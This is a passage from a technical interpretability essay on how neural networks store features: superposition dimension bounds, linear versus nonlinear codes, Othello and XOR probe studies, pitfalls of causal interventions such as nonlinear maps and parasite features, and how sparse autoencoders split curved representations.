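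The square comes from interference, the overlap between one feature's probe and the other active features. If k features can all push the reading in the same direction, each overlap has to be below about ε/k to keep the total error below ε. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be about k²/ε². For k = 100 and ε = 0.5, d is about 40,000. The logarithm appears because some of the millions of pairs overlap much more than is typical.

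This explains why random directions need so many dimensions, but a cleverer arrangement might need fewer. Garg and colleagues rule out any large improvement in three steps:

1. They put the overlaps between all probes and all features in a table. If there are too few dimensions, a theorem by Noga Alon implies that every large enough group of features contains a pair that overlaps by more than ε/k.
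2. With so many overlapping pairs, some probe must overlap by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. This follows from Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points.
3. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign. A text in which exactly those k features are active pushes the reading off by more than ε.

Adding a threshold to each probe barely helps, for the same reason. Suppose a probe gives a reading of 1 on a text that contains only its own feature. If k other features each overlap with the probe by more than 1/k, a text that contains only those features gives a reading above 1, so any threshold that detects the feature in the first text also falsely detects it in the second. To prevent this, the overlaps must be about as small as before.

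The proof covers only a single dot product followed by a function that never decreases, not gated neurons or whole MLP blocks. Garg and colleagues list two-layer decoders as a question for future work.

The theorem also assumes linear storage, so the figure of 920 applies to networks whose features are linearly represented but not linearly accessible. It does not apply to curved codes. Nonlinear storage could in principle be even more compact. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, mentions a code that lists the active features by number, along with their values. For 100 active features, this takes 200 numbers. However, a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, so identifying one of a million features would take two such numbers. A small error in a linear code changes the reading only slightly, but a small error in a feature's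 number would turn it into an unrelated feature. Vompa adds that these jumps make such a code very hard to learn by gradient descent.

### Typical inputs need far fewer dimensions

The theorem by Garg and colleagues requires the probes to work for every combination of k features, including the least favourable. On most texts, some overlaps push a reading up and others push it down, so they partly cancel and the total error grows as √k instead of k. With random directions in d dimensions, the error is about √(k/d), so keeping it below ε takes about k/ε² dimensions, which grows with k rather than k².

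The post *some costs of superposition* used this reasoning to estimate that at most d / (8 ln m) of m features can be active at once in d dimensions. The constant is too pessimistic. As a commenter noted, the formula gives a limit of 2.7 active features for 100 features in 100 dimensions, but those features could be orthogonal, so all 100 could be active at once.

Vompa proves a precise version. If the features have random directions and there is no other noise,

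d ≥ (2k / ε²) ln(2m / δ)

dimensions are enough to read every feature to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ for any given set of active features. For a million features, 100 of them active, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 15,300 dimensions. The construction that Garg and colleagues use to cover every input at once would take about 2.6 million, also with a 1% chance that the random directions turn out badly. (The figures in the table above leave out constants, so they aren't comparable with these.)

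If a network can tolerate errors on a small share of texts, the number of dimensions needed for linear decoding also grows roughly in proportion to k. This removes most of the advantage of nonlinear decoding and supports the linear view.

However, trained networks don't use random directions. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) calculated how many features can be active in 24 released sparse autoencoder dictionaries and 16 MLP output matrices before some feature becomes impossible to recover with any linear reader. All 40 reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions of the same number and dimension. When they trained autoencoders on a randomly initialized copy of a model, the interference was almost as low as with random directions, so the extra interference seems to come from what the trained model learned.

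Borobia and colleagues stress that this is also a worst-case result. Some of the overlap may be useful, because features that tend to occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December," can have similar directions, and each then strengthens the reading of the other. Vompa notes that unusual combinations, such as "Christmas in July," cause the difficulty.

### The cost in depth

Nonlinear decoders usually save dimensions but need extra steps. A typical one takes the dot product of the activation with each feature's vector, keeps the features with the largest results, and adds up their vectors. It then subtracts this sum from the actual activation, uses the remainder to correct its estimates, and repeats. The small recurrent networks with onion codes do something similar when they remove one token at a time.

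According to Vompa, earlier work proved that transformers can implement a learned version of this procedure. But each round takes roughly one MLP block, so ten rounds would use about a fifth of a 50-layer model.

Each round also needs a neuron for every feature it estimates. A transformer with a 920-dimensional residual stream typically has about 3,700 neurons per MLP, so one block can't decode a million features. Keeping all the decoded features linearly accessible for every input would also take the 20,000 or more dimensions that the compact code was meant to avoid using. A network with such a code could therefore unpack only the few features that the next computation needs. A researcher would find no layer where every feature is in linear form, and would have to look for each one in a different place.

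Vompa tested whether extra decoding steps help an SAE describe real activations. The models were Qwen3-4B, a language model, and CLIP, an image model. One SAE design adjusted all its estimates together in each round. Another added one feature at a time and subtracted it before choosing the next. The table shows how much each model's loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation:

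| Decoding method | Qwen3-4B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| 4 joint corrections | 0.098 | 0.029 |
| 16 joint corrections | 0.132 | 0.026 |
| 32 features, one at a time | 0.041 | 0.020 |

Removing one feature at a time reduced the damage by more than half in both models. Joint corrections helped in CLIP but not in Qwen, perhaps because language models have a few extremely strong features that distort the readings of the others until the decoder subtracts them. This suggests a single linear step misses some of the information in Qwen's activations. It doesn't show that Qwen's own later layers decode in several steps, and Vompa says it is unknown how far language models do this.

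### Computing on encrypted data

The points above depend on the assumption that a network must unpack a code before computing with it. Lampinen and colleagues give a counterexample from cryptography, homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces a new encrypted value, and decrypting that value gives the result that the same step would have produced on the original data.

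A small version of a scheme by van Dijk and colleagues, which Lampinen and colleagues cite, shows how this can work. The secret key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit b, which is 0 or 1, choose a random whole number q and a small random whole number r, and compute

c = 101q + 2r + b

To decrypt c, take the remainder after division by 101. If it is odd the bit is 1, and if it is even the bit is 0. Anyone can add and multiply the encrypted numbers without knowing the key:

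| | Encrypted number | Remainder | Decrypted bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 714 | 7 | 1 |
| Second bit | 407 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum | 1,121 | 10 | 0 |
| Product | 290,598 | 21 | 1 |

The sum encodes whether exactly one of the bits is 1, and the product encodes whether both are. Combinations of addition and multiplication can compute any function of any number of bits. The encrypted numbers themselves reveal very little about the bits. One is even and the other odd, although both stand for 1. A larger number is no more likely to stand for 1 than a smaller one, so a linear probe trained to read the bit from the encrypted number would do little better than chance.

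The example shows that using information doesn't require unpacking it. The form of the later layers doesn't guarantee unpacking either, since gated MLPs can add and multiply. A language model that computed this way would still have to produce ordinary next-token probabilities, so the output layer would have to be able to read its final answer. But a researcher who looked only at that answer would miss the steps that led to it.

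None of this is evidence that trained networks use such codes. Cryptographers design them to hide information, whereas ordinary training rewards accurate predictions and doesn't reward hiding information. The arithmetic would also be hard to implement in a network, because the encrypted numbers grow quickly and networks often compute with 16-bit numbers. The remainders grow too, and decryption fails once they exceed the key, so practical schemes need extra steps to keep them small.

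Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is generally too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar constraints may push trained networks toward simpler formats. Separately trained networks often develop similar representations, which would fit this suggestion. But Lampinen and colleagues also offer a less reassuring explanation for the similarity. All the networks may learn the same easy features, and these may dominate the comparison.

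Trained networks can compute with much simpler codes without unpacking them. For example, the small transformer trained on modular addition uses circles for the inputs to compute circles for their sum, then computes the logits directly from those. The sum does not appear along a single line at any layer, but a researcher who knows which period to look for can recover each circle's cosine and sine with linear probes.

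## How to test which encoding a later layer reads

A linear probe may fail because the network uses a nonlinear code or because the researcher trained the probe on the wrong variable. The Othello network is the best-known example of the second case.

### A linear probe trained on the wrong variable

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this network only on lists of moves. It seemed to store the board nonlinearly, because linear probes did poorly at classifying each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty.

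Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced black and white with "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent). The table shows the share of squares that each probe classified correctly:

| Probe | First layer | Fifth layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
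| Nonlinear, black or white | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Linear, untrained network | 37.0% | 34.8% | 37.0% |

The first probe failed because colour is a product of two simpler variables. Let m be 1 if a piece is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black exactly when m × p = 1. This is the exclusive or (XOR) problem again, and if both players move equally often, neither m nor p is correlated with colour. A linear probe can still recognize empty squares. A probe that found all of them and guessed the colour of every piece would be right about 73% of the time over a whole game, close to the 75% in the table.

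A nonlinear probe can multiply m by p itself. Its success on colour was therefore no evidence that the network does this multiplication.

To test whether the network uses "mine" and "yours," Nanda and colleagues added the corresponding vectors to the residual stream and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Without the added vectors, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position. Adding a vector to change a piece's owner reduced this to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from the more complicated edits using the nonlinear probe. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were 91 to 99.5% accurate, and notes that the rules for legal moves depend only on whose piece is where.

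This was a success for the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing colour from simpler, linear features. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Nanda and colleagues speculated that linear codes are common because matrix multiplication lets each neuron easily extract its own set of linear features. This modest form of the argument from linear maps gives a reason to expect linear codes.

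The board encoding doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than it computes the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the encoded board still worked in such positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use more than one method.

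### Linear probes for variables with no obvious use

Conversely, a linear probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In the post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Samuel Marks (2024) put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and versions containing "not." A linear probe on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether the resulting text contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not."

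The model has no obvious use for this combination. If the activation contained only one direction for "Alice" and one for "not," a linear probe could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe no longer did better than 75%, so its higher accuracy on the original model depended on something the model had learned.

One commenter suggested that the combination is a side effect of interference, because the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1 and the activation is

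a × u + b × v + 0.05 × ab × w

where u, v and w are perpendicular vectors of length one. The probe vector u + v − 40w gives a + b − 2ab, which is exactly the XOR of a and b. The probe works as long as the noise along w stays below about 0.01, even though w contributes almost nothing to the activation's length. Marks's plots fit this picture. "Not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third principal components, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth or seventh on.

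It is unclear how general the effect is. A commenter who combined "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, in a different model, got over 90% accuracy for each feature but at most 75% for the XOR. Another found that accuracy on Pythia-70M exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. Marks's main dataset was also small, with 3,000 statements for 5,120-dimensional activations. Some probes scored well below 50% because the training and test sets were not independent, but these scores disappeared with 10,000 texts.

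The XOR may be useful to the model. Another commenter noted that a model may need to combine "not" with other features to work out what a negated sentence means. Only an intervention could show whether later layers use the result.

Even an XOR that later layers don't use can affect a probe trained to detect a. If every training text has the same value of b, then a and the XOR are perfectly correlated, and the probe relies on both. When b changes, the XOR's contribution reverses. If the XOR varies as strongly as a, the two contributions cancel and the probe performs at chance. If it varies a third as strongly, the probe's signal falls by only 20%, from 1 + 1/9 to 1 − 1/9. In Marks's experiments, a probe for true statements transferred well from "Alice" to "Bob," but less well from statements without "not" to statements with it. Testing a probe on texts whose other features differ from the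 training texts is therefore an easy way to catch this problem.

### Why nonlinear maps do not settle the question

Interventions may not avoid these problems either. They show whether an edit changes the output, but researchers first have to decide which part of the activation carries the variable. Distributed alignment search, the method behind the calendar experiments, makes this choice by training a rotation of the activation's coordinates and swapping some of the new coordinates between inputs.

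A rotation can isolate only flat subspaces. To look for other codes, one could replace it with any invertible nonlinear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the test almost meaningless. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
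- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, the map can make any algorithm for the same task match the network perfectly, whatever the network computes. Because each activation identifies its input, the map can compute the algorithm's variables for that input and store them in the new coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can return an activation that makes the network produce the output the algorithm predicts.

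Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialized transformers almost certainly meet the second assumption, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail when the output layer has too few dimensions for its vocabulary.

They then trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, swapping this variable worked 100% of the time in untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Swaps also worked, but less reliably, in the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, even though those models never learned the task.

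An eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect swaps at every stage of training, even though the 410-million-parameter model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The success of swaps with a rotation roughly followed the model's own accuracy and became nearly perfect only by the end of training. In a second task, on whether pairs of vectors were equal, nonlinear swaps worked over 80% of the time even in an untrained network.

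In practice, such maps have limits that the theorem doesn't cover. The nonlinear swaps mostly failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. In the vector task, one proposed variable, the identity of the first vector, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the nonlinear map was too small. Given these results, it is useful to check that the method fails on a network that can't do the task and that it works on inputs unlike those in its training set.

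The results favour rotations, but rotations sometimes worked more often than the model answered correctly, so they too can produce some of the success themselves. Sutter and colleagues say that the pattern makes the linear representation hypothesis look more plausible, but that they can't justify this formally. They advise researchers to use linear maps when they have reason to believe the features are linear, which doesn't help researchers who are trying to find out whether the encoding is linear.

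### Linear maps can also mislead

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear maps can pass these tests for the wrong reason. Suppose one coordinate of the activation encodes a subject's gender, and another determines whether the verb is singular or plural. In sentences with "man" or "woman," the activations are

man = (−2, −1), woman = (2, −1)

and the verb is plural only when the second coordinate is positive. The gender coordinate has no effect on the verb.

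Next, we swap the part of the activation along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The dot products with this direction are −2.12 for "man" and 0.71 for "woman." Replacing the first with the second adds (2, 2) to the activation for "man," which becomes (0, 1). The model would now choose a plural verb. The edit has turned a difference in gender into a change in number, so it only looks as if the model uses gender to decide the verb's number.

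Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can always create such a feature if one direction separates the inputs into tight enough groups and another controls the output. Rotations can also create one, under stricter conditions. General linear maps are more flexible because they can measure a difference along one direction and make the edit along another. Forbidding the use of different directions would also exclude ordinary linear codes, since a feature's probe vector can differ from its representation vector.

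They found a more worrying case in Llama-3.1-8B. In 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so the usual method carries a one to the tens digit. Using a linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a "carry" variable. Swapping in its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81.

But when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two-dimensional subspace containing this variable, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.1%. They also moved activations to many points in the subspace and plotted the answers. The direction that separated problems with a carry from those without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by 10. For subject-verb agreement, a genuine feature, the two directions could be aligned. They could also use the same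 carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10.

In a deletion test, other parts of the model sometimes compensate for what the researcher removes, so a large drop in accuracy is stronger evidence than a small one. The evidence for the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B is stronger than the evidence for this carry variable, partly because setting those neurons to zero made the model much less accurate.

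### Start from the reader's weights

It is better to start with the component that is supposed to read the encoding. Nanda discovered the "mine" and "yours" directions after noticing a neuron in layer 5 of the Othello network. The neuron responded to white on square D1 and black on E2 on odd moves, and to the reverse on even moves. Comparing its input weights with the new probe directions then suggested that it responds when D1 is yours, E2 is mine and a third square is empty.

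The weights can also rule out a code. Multiplying the average activation for each day of the week by the reader's matrix gives seven points. If the points lie on an ellipse, the reader receives both coordinates of the circle. If they lie on a line, it receives only one. If they all coincide, it can respond to the day only through normalization, as with entropy neurons. The next step is to check what the reader's nonlinear part does with the coordinates.

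Feucht and colleagues compared weights with activity this way when they matched each of their 28 neurons to a circle. They searched all periods from 2 to 150, and the best match for a neuron's output vector was much closer than the average for all neurons in that layer.

The form of the component that reads an encoding also suggests how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues (2022) proposed the "architectural bottleneck principle", which says that a probe measuring what a component could extract should have the same form as the component. For an ungated neuron, the probe would be one dot product followed by a threshold, and for an attention head, it would be a product of two linear readings, each with as many dimensions as the head.

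For an MLP block, one can train separate linear probes on the block's input, the outputs of its real neurons and the update it adds to the residual stream. In the animal code, where the value a along one direction is 0 for neither animal, 1 for a cat and 2 for a dog, the input probe can't detect "cat." The neuron probe can, using ReLU(a) and ReLU(a − 1). If the update probe also can, the block has written the answer in a linear form. Otherwise, the block could have written the answer but didn't.

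A large set of randomly chosen neurons might also make "cat" linearly readable, so the second probe's accuracy needs to be compared with its accuracy on a copy of the block with shuffled input weights. This approach would also miss codes that take several steps to read, such as the onion code, on which both linear and ordinary nonlinear probes failed. A probe for those codes has to reproduce the whole sequence of steps.

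### Edits along the code and away from it

Weights show what a reader can respond to, and edits show whether it does. Edits of the same length in different directions are especially informative. On a weekday circle with a radius of 1, Monday and Tuesday are 0.87 apart. The table shows how two possible readers would respond if we moved Monday's activation by that distance in three directions, ignoring normalization:

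| Edit | Output of a Monday neuron | Day with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | Monday |
| To Tuesday | 0 | Tuesday |
| Toward the centre | 0 | Monday, by a smaller margin |
| Out of the plane | 0.38 | Monday |

The Monday neuron computes ReLU(w · h − 0.62), where w is Monday's activation. The other reader computes a dot product for each day and picks the highest. Both respond to the day, but moving the activation toward the centre can turn off the Monday neuron without changing the other reader's pick. When Engels and colleagues moved Mistral 7B's activations inside and outside the circle, the model's answers depended mainly on the angle, so it behaved more like the second reader.

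These comparisons need a control. When Gupta and colleagues tested whether positions between weekdays affect the predicted hour, they also made an edit of the same length in a random direction perpendicular to the circle. Without this random edit, one couldn't tell whether an effect came from the proposed direction or simply from disturbing the activation.

Large edits can produce activations that never occur normally, and the network's response to them may be a poor guide to its usual behaviour. For example, Feucht and colleagues needed a tenfold enlargement, so their edits show that the circles can influence the answer, but not how much they normally do.

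### Edits on which rival codes disagree

An edit is most useful when two proposed codes predict different results. Suppose a model adds a number of days to a weekday, and we want to know whether it stores the result on a weekday circle, on a circle with period 10, or along a straight line. Changing the sum in two different ways distinguishes them:

| Change in the sum | Weekday circle | Circle with period 10 | Straight line |
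|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 10 | No movement | 252° | 7 units |
| From 4 to 14 | 154° | No movement | 10 units |

If we copy only the part of the activation that carries the result, a model using the weekday circle should respond to the second change but not the first. A model using the circle with period 10 should do the reverse, and one using the straight line should respond to both. A real model may combine several codes, but the pattern of responses still shows which distinctions each subspace preserves. This is why the comparison of sums with the same month as their answer worked.

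The codes being compared should have equal numbers of dimensions or adjustable parameters, since a more flexible code will usually fit better. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, compared their number helix with a polynomial that had the same number of terms. Even then, a successful edit based on one code doesn't rule out others. For instance, onion edits also worked on recurrent networks that had a separate linear subspace for each position.

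Testing on a new task helps rule out coincidences. The addition probes of Feucht and colleagues changed answers to calendar questions, which a map that had only memorized sums would be unlikely to do.

### Do values between the known points occur?

According to Gupta and colleagues, a curved code such as the weekday circle is continuous only if ordinary inputs produce activations between the known points and those activations affect the output as intermediate values would.

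Averages can make the first requirement look easier to meet than it is. Suppose half the prompts produce Monday's activation, (1, 0), and half produce Wednesday's, (−0.22, 0.97). Their average, (0.39, 0.49), has the same angle as Tuesday's activation, although no prompt produced an activation near Tuesday's. Gupta and colleagues therefore analyzed each cluster individually when prompts about uncertainty between two days produced separate clusters.

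For ordinary text, they used a third of their web excerpts to find the plane of the circle and searched the rest for activations that fall between the days, so the excerpts they searched couldn't influence the choice of plane. After removing the effect of context, they found seven clusters, which agree with the sensitivity map of the weekday circle.

This kind of test can show that intermediate values are common, but not that they never occur, because web text may contain few examples of a value that a model represents well. The values may also occur without later layers using them, so testing the second requirement needs a separate intervention.

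### How sparse autoencoders split a curve

All these tests begin with a proposed code, and the tools for proposing codes mostly assume linearity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example of a pretrained large language model with a nonlinear representation of a causal variable. Weekday circles count as linear here because they lie in a flat subspace. The number helix and the character-count curve also lie in flat subspaces, so they aren't clear counterexamples. But swaps based on rotations could not have isolated a code that needs a nonlinear map, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that none exist.

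Researchers can use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without first proposing a variable, but SAEs tend to break a curve into pieces. With a fixed offset, an SAE could reproduce the weekday circle from two perpendicular dictionary vectors, scaled by 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, but both would be active on nearly every day. The penalty on active vectors therefore favours a separate vector for each day, if the dictionary has enough vectors.

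Using one vector at a time works less well for a variable that can take any value around the circle. With 20 evenly spaced vectors and only one active, the error can reach 16% of the circle's radius. Activating two neighbouring vectors removes this error. The crosscoder features for Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count combine in roughly this way.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of vectors spans the subspace containing the curve, and the SAE uses that group for every point. In *shattering*, different vectors cover separate parts of the curve. In *dilution*, many vectors with overlapping ranges are active, and no small group can reproduce the whole curve.

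Capture of a curve that lies in k dimensions is provably possible if some group of k dictionary vectors spans those dimensions and any two vectors in the dictionary overlap by less than 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a six-dimensional curve like Haiku's. A dictionary with one vector for each day of the week exceeds the limit, because neighbouring days overlap by 0.62. The proof also assumes an ideal decoder that finds the best sparse combination, which a trained SAE only approximates.

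To test when SAEs capture a shape, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data in 128 dimensions from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. SAEs captured the shapes best when about four dictionary vectors could be active at once. The shapes shattered when fewer could be active and became diluted when many more could.

The SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B were diluted. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a curve even when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions the curve occupied. All of these SAEs explained over 85% of the variance in the activations, so a good overall reconstruction doesn't mean that an SAE captures a curve in a usable form.

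This may explain some familiar problems with SAEs. Two training runs can divide the same curve at different places and so learn different features. Changing one feature can also push the activation off the curve. For example, adding Monday's vector to Tuesday's activation gives a point halfway between the two days in angle but 1.8 times the circle's radius from the centre.

### Putting the pieces back together

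Researchers can try to group the pieces after training. Engels and colleagues grouped vectors that point in similar directions, which works for neighbouring days but not for distant ones. On the ideal circle, the cosine similarity is 0.62 between Monday and Tuesday but −0.90 between Monday and Thursday.

Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 when feature i is active and −1 when it isn't, then fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

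probability of s ∝ exp(sum over pairs of Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + sum of hᵢ sᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active by itself. Jᵢⱼ measures the direct relationship between two features after the model has accounted for the others. Either a positive or a negative J can reveal a group. J is mostly positive in capture, because the features in a group are active together, and strongly negative in shattering, because one feature excludes another.

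The exclusion is informative because unrelated features sometimes coincide. If two independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, we would expect both to be active on 50,000 of the 500 million tokens that Bhalla and colleagues used to train their SAEs. If they are never active together, they may be two values of the same variable.

In an SAE for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, as well as the previously unknown curve for scientific uncertainty. But Bhalla and colleagues call this grouping a workaround. Features that respond to several unrelated things blur the pattern, and the groups can only be as good as the features the SAE has learned. A group also describes which activations occur, not how the later layer reads them, so the tests on that layer's weights and outputs are still necessary.

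Another approach is to use a tool that can represent curved structure. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) use bilinear autoencoders, whose features are quadratic functions of the activation. A single quadratic feature, such as x₁² + x₂², can have the same value everywhere on a circle, which is impossible for a nonzero dot product. The feature can therefore detect that an activation lies on the circle, but other features have to identify where on the circle it lies.
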